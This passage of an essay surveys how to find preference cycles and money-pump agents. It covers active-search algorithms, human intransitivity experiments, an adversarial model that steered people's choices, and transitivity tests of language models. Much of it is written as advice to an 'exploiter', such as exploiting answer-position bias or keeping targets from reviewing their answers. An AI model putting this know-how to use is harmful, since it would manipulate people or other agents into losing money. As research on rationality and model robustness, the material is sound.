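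A model can build in a realistic base rate of cycles by adding the utility kernel to the general kernel. Each preference then has a ranking part and a part specific to the pair. For very different options, about 2.7% of triples are cyclic if the pair-specific part accounts for a tenth of the variance, and about 0.3% if it accounts for a hundredth. The exploiter can estimate the base rate from a few hundred random triples and set the pair-specific share of the variance to match.

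Changing the model is not enough if the exploiter still chooses queries by information gain. For a consistent agent with a base rate of 2%, a query that closes a chain yields about 0.3 bits, because the answer is fairly predictable. A comparison between two options that have not appeared in any earlier query yields a full bit. Information gain therefore ranks the new pair higher, even though its answer cannot complete a cycle, while the triple score ranks the chain-closing query higher.

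The search then goes as follows:

1. Ask about enough random pairs to fit the model.
2. Find the triple with the highest score and query whichever of its pairs is least certain.
3. Update the model and repeat until three clear preferences form a circle.
4. Confirm the triple with fresh queries.

With 100 options there are only 161,700 triples to score, which takes a computer little time and uses no queries.

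### Searching for targets instead of a map

Machine-learning researchers have studied a more general version of this problem, called active search. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) considers a searcher who wants to find as many members of a rare class as possible, such as fraudulent transactions or promising drugs. An accurate model of everything else is useful only if it helps the searcher find more members of the rare class.

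With one query left, the best choice is the item most likely to be a target. When more queries remain, looking ahead can find more targets. Suppose two items have a 25% chance of both being targets and otherwise neither is, while a third item has an independent 30% chance. A greedy searcher with two queries tries the third item first and then one of the linked pair, finding 0.55 targets on average. A searcher who looks ahead tries one of the pair first, then queries the other if the first is a target and the third item if it isn't. This finds 0.725 targets on average. Garnett and colleagues prove that the benefit of looking further ahead can be arbitrarily large.

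They tested the method on a network of 38,079 scientific papers, of which 2,198 came from one machine-learning conference. The searcher had 500 queries to find papers from that conference. A random search would find 29 on average. The greedy rule found 167, looking two steps ahead found 180, and looking three steps ahead found 187, so most of the improvement over random search came from querying likely targets rather than from looking further ahead.

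An exploiter's targets are cyclic triples, which can cluster as related papers do. In the block construction of Fox and Sudakov with 1,000 options and ε = 0.01, about one random triple in 560 is cyclic. If the exploiter replaces one member of a known cyclic triple with a random option, the new triple is cyclic about 3% of the time, or 16 times as often. Testing the new triple also takes at most two new comparisons, because the two remaining options have already been compared.

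The search for cycles differs from Garnett's setting in two ways. First, testing a triple takes one to three comparisons, depending on what the exploiter has already asked, so the exploiter should weigh the triple's score against the number of comparisons it needs. Second, an exploiter may need only one cycle, and then has less reason to look for clusters. Looking ahead is more useful to an exploiter who wants several cycles so as to pick the one with the highest fees. The number of queries the method would save in a search for cycles depends on how well the options' features predict where the cycles are, and the results for scientific papers do not show what that number would be.

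### Adaptive experiments on theories of choice

Economists and psychologists already use adaptive queries to study how people choose, usually to find out which theory describes a person best. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, by Ray, Golovin and colleagues, applies such a method to six theories of choice between gambles, including expected value and prospect theory.

People answer inconsistently, so one theory is compatible with many sets of answers. BROAD groups each theory and its noisy variations into one class of hypotheses. It draws a line between every two hypotheses in different classes, with a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and BROAD picks the question with the highest expected weight of cut lines. Questions that only separate hypotheses within one class have no value under this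 rule, but they would under information gain.

Ray reports that BROAD needed fewer questions than information gain in simulations where the correct theory was known. If the least likely hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, BROAD's expected number of questions is guaranteed to be at most about seven times that of the best possible strategy. In an experiment with 57 people at Caltech and UCLA, prospect theory described the most participants, followed by expected value.

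All six theories give each gamble a single number, so none of them can produce cyclic preferences. BROAD would have to classify a person with a stable cycle as a noisy follower of one of the six. The method would allow another class for agents with cyclic preferences. With that class added, once an agent had chosen A over B and B over C, asking it to choose between C and A would be more useful, because the answer separates that class from the others.

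*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loop to measure traits such as risk aversion and patience. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, an established method would need about four times as many questions to match that accuracy. In a survey of 2,000 people in the United States, DOSE was also faster to administer and gave more stable results over time. A related method, adaptive design optimisation, picks the question that best separates competing theories of risky choice. Gonzalez, one of its developers, describes tests of it in simulations.

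When each question depends on earlier answers, someone who understands the procedure could lie at first to get more lucrative gambles later. Ray ran a version of the experiment that encouraged participants to do this and found no sign that they did. An agent that expects a money pump has a stronger motive to lie, since a few false early answers could steer the search away from its cycles.

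## Experiments on people

Few people will answer more than several hundred questions, which rules out most of the searches described so far. Psychologists who look for preference cycles therefore start with a theory of choice that allows cycles and pick three options for which the theory predicts a cycle, according to *Testing Transitivity* (2021).

Ordinary questions rarely produce cycles. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared statements about motives two at a time and could also answer "equally important". On average, 4% of a student's triples violated transitivity, and about 60% of the students had no violations. Random answers would have violated transitivity in about half of the triples. At a rate of 4%, an exploiter would need to test about 25 triples to find one violation, which might be a mistake rather than a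 real cycle.

### Small steps in the odds

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, which gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Between adjacent gambles on the list, the black part differed by 1/24 of the disc, which is easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and take the better odds. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, but e to a.

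This design works as a search strategy because the experimenter doesn't need to know how large a difference in odds a person will ignore. The five gambles contain a cycle whether the person starts to choose by the odds when gambles are two, three or four steps apart. The experimenter can find the cycle with five comparisons, four between neighbours and one between a and e, and can reduce it to a cyclic triple with at most two more.

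Salespeople can use the same structure. In Tversky's example, a buyer starts with a basic car for $2,089, then adds power steering, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. The final price is $2,593, and the buyer might now prefer the basic car. Tversky suggests that people often overlook their own cycles because they never compare their final choice with one they rejected earlier.

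Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by asking them about those five pairs three times each. To pass, a student had to choose e over a, and the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs. Eight students passed. A student without a cycle could also pass, for example by ranking the gambles e, a, b, c, d, and someone who answered by flipping a coin would pass about 16% of the time.

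The eight students then chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices. Student 1, for example, chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%. In this student's majority choices, each gamble beat exactly two others, which produces five cyclic triples, the maximum for five options.

These results don't measure how common cycles are, because Tversky screened for the students most likely to have them and never gave the main test to the other ten. His stated aim was to learn whether reliable cycles can be produced at all, and under what conditions. An exploiter who can choose between targets could use screening to decide, with few questions, whom to question further. Screening took 15 answers per student about the test gambles, compared with 200 in the main experiment.

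The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Tversky gave the screening questions to another 36 students, using three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 passed. When the steps in the odds were twice as large, six did, about as many as if all 36 had chosen at random. When the steps in the prizes were 10 cents instead of 25, eight passed. Tversky lists seven earlier experiments that found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity, and argues that without a model to guide the choice of options, researchers are unlikely to find any.

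### Fitting the options to the person

In a second experiment, Tversky tailored the options to each person. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. In the first session, they compared ten applicants, and those with higher intellectual ability had lower scores on the other two scales. Tversky invited back the fifteen students who mostly ignored small differences in intellectual ability but based their choices on large ones.

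Tversky used each student's 45 answers to estimate how large a difference in intellectual ability had to be before the student chose by ability. He then gave each student five new applicants, spaced so that neighbours differed in ability by less than this threshold and the two at the ends differed by more.

Two weeks later, the students chose the less intellectually able of two neighbours in 140 of 180 choices, but chose the less able of the two at the ends in only 2 of 45. About 31% of the triples were cyclic. Coin flips would have produced 25%, so the number of cycles is weak evidence by itself, but they would not have produced the pattern Tversky predicted. None of the students realised their preferences were intransitive. A few emphatically denied it and asked to see the record.

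Tversky also proved a theorem about people who compare options one attribute at a time. Suppose *u*ᵢ(A) is the value of option A on attribute *i*, and a person prefers A to B when

Σ φᵢ(*u*ᵢ(A) − *u*ᵢ(B)) > 0.

The function φᵢ determines how much a difference on attribute *i* counts. With three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling a difference always doubles its weight. Someone who gives small differences less than their proportional weight must therefore have a cycle in their preferences. Tversky adds that the cycle could be very difficult to find for an experimenter who does not know the functions.

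### Transitive preferences that change

People may also give cyclic answers because they switch between transitive orders. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tested whether such switching could explain Tversky's results. If every answer follows some transitive order, the shares of answers that favor A over B, B over C, and C over A can add up to at most 200%, because any single order agrees with at most two of these choices.

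For Tversky's student 1, the three shares given above add up to 215%. But with only 20 answers per pair, the standard error of this sum is about 17 percentage points, so the excess over 200% could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. Tversky had counted five violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but they cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne that found only one of these significant.

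Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set in which all gambles had the same average value, and a third in which the prizes were goods such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. One student significantly exceeded the limit in both cash sets, and nobody did in the goods set. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, but it would miss slight violations more often.

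The same data show why counting cycles can mislead. If we divide each student's answers into 20 rounds, with every pair asked once per round, 11% of the triples are cyclic for Tversky's gambles, 12% for the second set and 3% for the third. One student's answers to the second set contained 49 cyclic triples out of 200 but fitted the model of changing transitive preferences perfectly.

Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, note that studies reach different conclusions depending on how they model variation in choices. They ask how people are transitive as well as whether they are. As their title indicates, they favor the view that people have transitive preferences but differ in how their choices vary.

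*Risky decision making* reports that recent studies failed to replicate Tversky's pattern, but *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, reviews six replications and finds that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times as well as choices. In two existing datasets, it finds cycles that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain. Response times could also help an exploiter, because measuring them takes no extra queries.

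The 200% limit also misses some real cycles, as Birnbaum (2011) showed in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. For example, a person could have a cycle on some days and the reverse cycle on others, and choose each option in every pair half the time overall. An exploiter who kept each day's answers separate would find a cycle every day.

A money pump may work even on transitive preferences if they change. The statistical objection is therefore more serious for an exploiter: some of Tversky's cycles may have been chance patterns that would have disappeared with more questions.

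### Gambles that most people ranked in a circle

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a mathematical paradox described by Steinhaus and Trybula. Take these three gambles:

- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times in three, Y pays more than gamble Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always chooses the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Butler and Pogrebna used this idea to design ten triples of gambles, adjusting the prizes with what they call informed guesswork and personal judgement. They added an eleventh triple, based on standard preference-reversal bets, as a control.

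One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered every pair twice, with other tasks in between. Their answers to the triple above formed a cycle 59% of the time, compared with 6% in the control. The ten designed triples averaged 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips, but the students weren't choosing at random, since they gave the same answer both times to 68% of the questions.

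In the first round, 59 of the 100 students gave the same cycle, preferring Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Transitive preferences that change between answers cannot explain a share this large. If a person draws a transitive order independently before each answer, any particular cycle can appear at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. The paradox had helped Butler and Pogrebna choose options that produced cycles, but the students' cycle ran in the opposite direction to the paradox, so an exploiter who relied on it for the direction would have offered the wrong trades.

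The effect was also sensitive to the prizes. In another triple, Butler and Pogrebna raised X's lower prize from £3 to £5 and changed Z's prizes from £27 and £5 to £30 and £3. This reduced the share of cycles from 59% to 21%.

Birnbaum's *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020) used the repeated answers to separate real cycles from mistakes. In the model, each person has one true set of preferences and each question has its own error rate. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of students had the dominant cycle. The average across all 11 was 18%. Butler replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020) that these results generally support the original findings.

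The model fitted the strongest triple poorly because the students' answers changed too much between the two rounds. Before the second round, the students had to rank all three gambles. The number with the original cycle then fell from 59 to 39, but the number with the reverse cycle rose from 0 to 18. Eight students reversed all three preferences, so they would have refused every trade that an exploiter had prepared for the first cycle.

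The study gives a rough measure of how much targeted search helps. In the strongest triple, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle both times, compared with at most one in the control. But much of the search happened before these students answered anything. Butler and Pogrebna had worked out the prizes on paper and tried them on a pilot group of 27 people, 19 of whom had a cycle in this triple. An exploiter could likewise find a promising triple by questioning other people, then ask the target only three questions.

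### Trading on preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic also designed their bets to a fixed pattern, pairing a bet with better odds with one offering a larger prize. They found preference reversals in the laboratory in 1971 and again in a Las Vegas casino in 1973, and *Preference Reversal* describes the effect as robust.

In most preference reversals, people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* reports that the opposite reversal is far less common. An exploiter can therefore ask for the choice first, and ask for the two prices only if the person picks the safer bet. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked people to evaluate bets that they would play once, 10 times or 100 times. They found the usual reversals for single plays but weaker ones for repeated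 plays, so it is better to offer each bet as a single play.

Several experiments have tested what happens when people lose money through their reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien traded on reversals in a 1985 experiment, and Chu and Chu (1990) studied them in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. In such experiments, reversals often become less frequent or less systematic as people gain experience. People can also learn without losing money, for instance by watching the lotteries played before making any decisions.

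This limits how much an exploiter can take. If Lichtenstein's student had changed his answers after three cycles at 149 points each, he would have lost 447 points, less than the 550 he first paid for bet A.

A person can also lose less and still show a reversal. If the student had lowered his price for bet A to 420 points and kept his price for bet B at 400, he would still have shown a reversal, but Lichtenstein could have taken only 19 points per lap. We therefore can't tell from the number of reversals alone how much a person can still lose to a pump after starting to learn.

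Losses make people change their answers, and pointing out their cycles may do so too. Tversky cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon that found some evidence that people tend to make their choices transitive when someone does this. An exploiter should therefore avoid asking a target to explain or review their answers.

### Steering choices with a learned model

An exploiter who can't ask a target many questions can learn from other people's answers instead. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

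1. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task, using data from ordinary participants.
2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to manipulate the network's choices.
3. They used the adversary on new participants.

In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to make people choose one particular square. It decided in advance which squares would carry a reward on each trial, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It tended to place the target square's rewards on trials where people were likely to choose that square, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to notice. People chose the target square 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50%.

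In the second task, people had to press a key for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and did not see people's responses. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, people could send part of their money to the adversary, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. The adversary began with generous repayments to win their trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to equalize earnings, and it reduced the gap between what the two players earned.

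None of these experiments searched for preference cycles. The adversary steered people's choices, so its success rates do not indicate how often a similar system would find a money pump. The experiments do show that a model trained on some people's choices can help manipulate other people, as long as the model learns from the kind of agent being manipulated. The adversary designed for people got the network trained on human choices to make the target choice 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary designed for a simple learning algorithm.

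### Few questions and long memories

Even the most thorough of these experiments asked too few questions to detect cycles with small margins. Suppose someone chooses their preferred option in each pair 60% of the time. With 20 answers per pair, they will show a majority for the wrong option 13% of the time and a tie 12% of the time. If they have a cyclic triple, all three majorities will be correct only 43% of the time. As calculated earlier, identifying such a triple reliably takes about 330 queries with a fixed number of repeats. Regenwetter and colleagues asked each student 600 questions about their three sets of gambles, which is too few for two such triples.

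The experiments also tested each person on few options. Tversky's main test used five gambles, which form only ten triples, and Butler and Pogrebna tested 11 separate triples. Such data can show that a person has a cycle among certain options, but not how many cycles the same person would have among a hundred goods, or how far from transitive those preferences would be.

Asking more questions gives people more chances to remember their answers. Tversky tried to make remembering harder by using irrelevant gambles for half of the questions in his main test. The students weren't sure afterwards whether any pair had come up more than once. Regenwetter and colleagues also mixed in other gambles and never repeated a pair within five trials from the same set. These measures make the answers more independent, but they use up questions that could have tested other triples.

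Researchers also learn little from experiments on people once trading has begun, because a person who has lost money remembers the loss and the experimenter cannot start again with a fresh copy of that person.

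## Experiments on AI systems

An experimenter can ask an AI system tens of thousands of questions, putting each one to a fresh copy that has no memory of the others. Most of the relevant experiments use language models. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) collected 60,000 choices between gambles from ten language models, and no choice could influence another.

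### Reading a choice probability directly

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and these scores determine how likely each token is. If the model answers only "A" or "B", and the two answers have scores *u*_A and *u*_B, it answers "A" with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ)).

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, a score gap of 0.41 produces a 60/40 split. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the same gap produces a split of about 69/31. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always gives the answer with the higher score. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is a standard economic model of noisy choice, except that a researcher can sometimes read the scores instead of inferring them from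 choices.

When a model picks one option over another 60% of the time, an exploiter who sees only its answers needs about 54 questions on average to identify the preferred option with a sequential test, while one who can read the model's scores for the options needs two, one for each order of the options. Anyone can read the scores of an open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters. With closed models, access depends on the developer. Buchanan and Foster could read the probabilities of the first token for Google's model, but had to sample answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, 25 times per question in the transitivity test.

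### How common cycles are

The broadest survey is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually sent each prompt ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so they chose the pairs adaptively:

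1. Compare each outcome with a fixed number of random others, and fit a Thurstone model to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet queried, look for those with similar estimated utilities whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
3. Query a random batch of these pairs, and fill up the batch with other random pairs if there are too few.
4. Refit the model and return to step 2.

This procedure works well for fitting a utility model but tends to skip the comparisons that could expose a cycle. To measure cycles, Mazeika and colleagues sampled random triples from the resulting preference data. The probability of a cycle fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models.

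If 1% of triples are cyclic, an exploiter would need to test 100 random triples on average to find a cycle, which takes about 233 comparisons. Asking for ten answers in each order would require about 4,700 queries, while reading the token probabilities once per order would require about 470. Even if only 0.1% of triples were cyclic, the 500 outcomes would contain about 20,700 cyclic triples.

Some of the cycles may be due to chance, since a single round of questions with a 1% error rate produces false cycles in about 1% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models choose more decisively, so part of the decline in cycles may be due to less noise.

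Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of risk). Their transitivity test for the open-weight models used 1,080 prompts, enough for 180 triples with every pair shown in both orders. They scored a triple only if the first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then checked whether the model chose A over C.

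Every cyclic triple passes this filter, but some transitive ones don't, so the failure rate is an upper limit on the share of tested triples that are cyclic. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, for Qwen 3 (8B), but its results table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a failure rate of 14.3%.

| Study | Model | Cyclic triples | Triples to test per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Largest models | below 1% | more than 100 |
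| Buchanan and Foster | Claude 4.5 Haiku | at most 14.3% | at least 7 |
| | Qwen 3 (8B) | at most 4.3% | at least 23 |
| | Gemma 4 (31B) | at most 3.2% | at least 31 |
| | Qwen 3 (14B) | at most 1.7% | at least 59 |
| | Gemma 2 (9B) | at most 1.4% | at least 71 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | at most 1.3% | at least 77 |
| | Ministral 3 (8B), Llama 3.1 (8B) | at most 0.6% | at least 167 |

The other four models (Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had no failures. The Llama test had at most 180 triples, so its result is compatible with a base rate of up to about 1.7%.

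The portfolio figures are only a rough guide to random triples. A score of 0.994 with at least one failure means at least 154 of the 180 triples passed the filter. In random triples, the second option would rank in the middle only about a third of the time, so the test must have used triples whose likely order was clear in advance. If the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found has continued, the strongest models of late 2026 have even fewer cycles, but neither study tested them.

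An exploiter can't easily predict which models have more cycles from how well a utility function fits their choices. Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple formula that rises with return and falls with risk. It explained 97.7% of the variation in score gaps for Gemma 4 (31B) and 88.6% for Llama 3.1 (8B), yet the Gemma model failed the transitivity test about five times as often. A poor fit may mean that the model ranks portfolios by a different formula, which need not produce cycles.

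Training a model to follow a utility function did not reliably remove cycles either. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have different attitudes to risk. The nearly risk-neutral version had no failures, but the more risk-averse one failed in 4.2% of scored triples, compared with 0.6% before training.

### Gambles that work on people

Song and colleagues tested whether gambles that psychologists had used to look for preference cycles in people would also produce cycles in language models. They used three sets of gambles from Tversky's work and two from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, each with five gambles, and wrote the questions in six formats. Ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models answered every question in both orders with ten random seeds. This gave 20 answers per pair for each of the 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format.

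They compared two models of transitive choice with one that did not require transitivity. They found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in one of the 300 combinations, and in ten they found it against preferences that change but remain transitive. Seven of these 11 failures came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. All 11 came from language models with additional training to follow instructions or hold conversations, and six occurred when the prompts gave prizes with a dollar sign and odds as percentages.

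These results don't yield a base rate, because each set contains ten triples and the test only flags sets with strong enough evidence. They do suggest that an exploiter can't rely on gambles that produce cycles in people to produce them in AI systems. Tversky's design works when someone ignores small differences in the odds, and these models may not do that. One set may also have been faulty, because as printed it includes a gamble with the same odds as another but a smaller prize.

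Passing the test does not show that a model has stable preferences. If a model always answered "Gamble 1", combining both orders would give ten answers for each option in every pair. By my calculation, this result would favour changing transitive preferences over the unrestricted model by a factor of about 19, even though the agent has no preferences. The test of weak stochastic transitivity would be inconclusive. The base versions of Llama, which had no additional training, consistently fitted the model of changing preferences best, so some of them may have answered this way.

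### When the order of the options decides

Language models favour certain answer positions when two options are close in value. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret answering "A" in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders made utility models fit better for a wide range of language models.

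Buchanan and Foster measured the effect by offering models two identical portfolios. Ministral 3 (8B) gave one of the two labels about 96% of the probability on average, and several models gave one label almost all of it. Only Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B) came close to an even split. Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence, because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way.

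That is true of identical options, but an exploiter could profit from options that are only close in value. Suppose an agent picks whichever option is listed first when it compares a car with any sum between $2,500 and $3,500. The exploiter lists the car first and sells it to the agent for $3,500, then lists $2,500 first and buys the car back at that price. The agent loses $1,000 each time this repeats. GPT-4o's answers at three prices don't show how wide its range is, and a model may answer differently when the offer is real. Still, averaging over both orders to avoid false cycles would make this agent look indifferent and hide that it can be exploited.

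Adding a third option can also change a close choice. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was clearly worse than the original two, so it should not have affected the choice between them. For Gemma 4 (31B), the average score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. The favoured portfolio usually stayed the same, so this effect would help an exploiter mainly when the original two were nearly tied.

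### Inconsistent choices without a cycle

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied inconsistencies in seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, every model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders, with four versions of the prompt and random labels.

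The main measure is the average violation of strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers order the three items in each triple by how often the model chooses them overall. If these are A, B and C, the violation is

max(max(*p*(AB), *p*(BC)) − *p*(AC), 0),

where *p*(AB) is the share of answers that favour A over B. The earlier example with shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 has a violation of 0.1 but no cycle.

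This measure can also miss cycles. The formula gives zero for the cycle in which the agent favours B over A, C over B, and A over C, because *p*(AC) is the largest of the three shares. An average violation therefore can't be converted into a number of random triples.

To test whether noise could explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues built a comparison model in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their overall success rates. They simulated answers from it 1,000 times for each combination of AI model and task. The real violations were almost always significantly larger than the simulated ones. The excess remained when they looked at one prompt version and one order at a time, with medians from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

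Some of the violations are real cycles. In the runaway-car task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The result rules out a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every option, but not one whose noise differs between options. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each option its own amount of noise. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 8, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent then chooses A over B 63% of the time, B over C 84%, and A over C 75%. This violates the strong condition, which requires at least 84% for A over C, but all three majorities follow the ranking. Such an agent has no majority cycles, however many queries the exploiter makes.

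### Noise, several rankings or an unavoidable flaw

If cycles are only noise around one ranking, repeating the questions should make them disappear. An exploiter would see most cycles among nearly tied options, use many queries to check them, and find none that persist.

Noise in the answers cannot explain all the cycles in language models. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of open-weight models directly, so sampling did not affect those results. Qwen 3 (8B) still failed in 4.3% of scored triples. But many of these cycles could have tiny margins and disappear with a slight change in wording or a small fee.

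Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that wording can affect a model's answers more than random variation does. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events using several phrasings of the same question. For 12.5% of the questions, GPT-4's probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points between phrasings. Random variation, measured by repeating identical questions, accounted for less than a fifth of these differences. This is a further reason to spread repeats over several wordings.

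Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several transitive rankings and uses one of them for each answer, which they liken to a parliament. To model this, they give each ranking a weight and add a chance that the answer is a coin flip. On held-out pairs, their model predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car.

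On this view, cycles should cluster around the items whose positions differ between rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings but 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Triples that included Denver violated the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. An exploiter who finds one such item could test more triples that contain it.

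The view also limits how lopsided a cycle can be. Under the 200% limit described earlier, the three choice probabilities around a cycle can't all exceed two thirds. Confirming the most lopsided cycle the limit allows would take about 52 queries with a sequential test designed for that margin. The limit does not apply if the agent draws its answers at a lower temperature than the one at which the rankings were mixed, because that makes the answers more decisive.

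But several rankings do not explain all the violations either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted model put nearly all the weight on a single ranking. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, even though its excess violations (0.077) were among the largest in the study. A single ranking with the noise that Chawla and colleagues assume cannot produce such violations. They acknowledge that they have not independently confirmed the rankings, and that correlated noise could look the same.

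Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that cycles are unavoidable in any system that chooses by predicting the next word. An agent with coherent preferences picks the action with the highest expected value. A next-word predictor picks an answer because it is a likely continuation of the question, and likely answers to separate questions need not fit together. In one example, the model assigns these probabilities to possible rankings:

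- A, B, C: 40%
- B, C, A: 20%
- C, A, B: 20%
- C, B, A: 20%

If the model's answers reflect these probabilities, it will choose A over B 60% of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. A model that always gives the most likely answer will make all three choices every time, even though every ranking to which it assigns a probability is transitive.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the probabilities of different answers are consistent with what the answers mean, and that the model is uncertain enough about the ranking. If one ranking has more than half of the probability, a model that gives the most likely answer follows that ranking on every pair and has no cycle. Many distributions without such a majority also produce no cycles. If the probabilities of the six possible rankings of three options were drawn uniformly at random, only one triple in 16 (about 6%) would be cyclic.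 The largest models' cycle rate of below 1% suggests that real models are less uncertain than this, or that their uncertainty rarely takes the form that creates cycles.

Even if Goldstein is right that some cycles must exist, the argument doesn't show how common they are, so a search could still take a long time. If the argument is correct, larger models will continue to have cycles. Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from dangerous AI systems.

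The argument is weaker when all the questions come in a single conversation. The model's earlier answers are then part of its input, and it can make later answers consistent with them, so Goldstein suggests that each conversation may have its own coherent agent. An exploiter should therefore ask the three questions in separate conversations to find a cycle, then ask them all in one conversation to check whether the cycle still appears.

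Goldstein claims that a model that samples its answers, instead of always giving the most likely one, becomes pumpable if it gives some probability to two different rankings. Such an agent can be pumped without a preference cycle or even a third option. Suppose it chooses A over B 60% of the time, answers every offer independently, and is charged a fee too small to affect its choices. It will sometimes pay to swap A for B and then pay to swap back, paying a fee about once every 2.1 offers on average. With a cycle in which the agent makes each preferred choice 60% of the time, it pays about once every 1.7 offers.

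The difference is far greater for a decisive agent. If it chooses its favoured option 99% of the time, going back and forth takes about 50 offers per fee, while a cycle takes about one. Finding a cycle is therefore most useful when the agent's answers are not very noisy.

### Guided search in a chess engine

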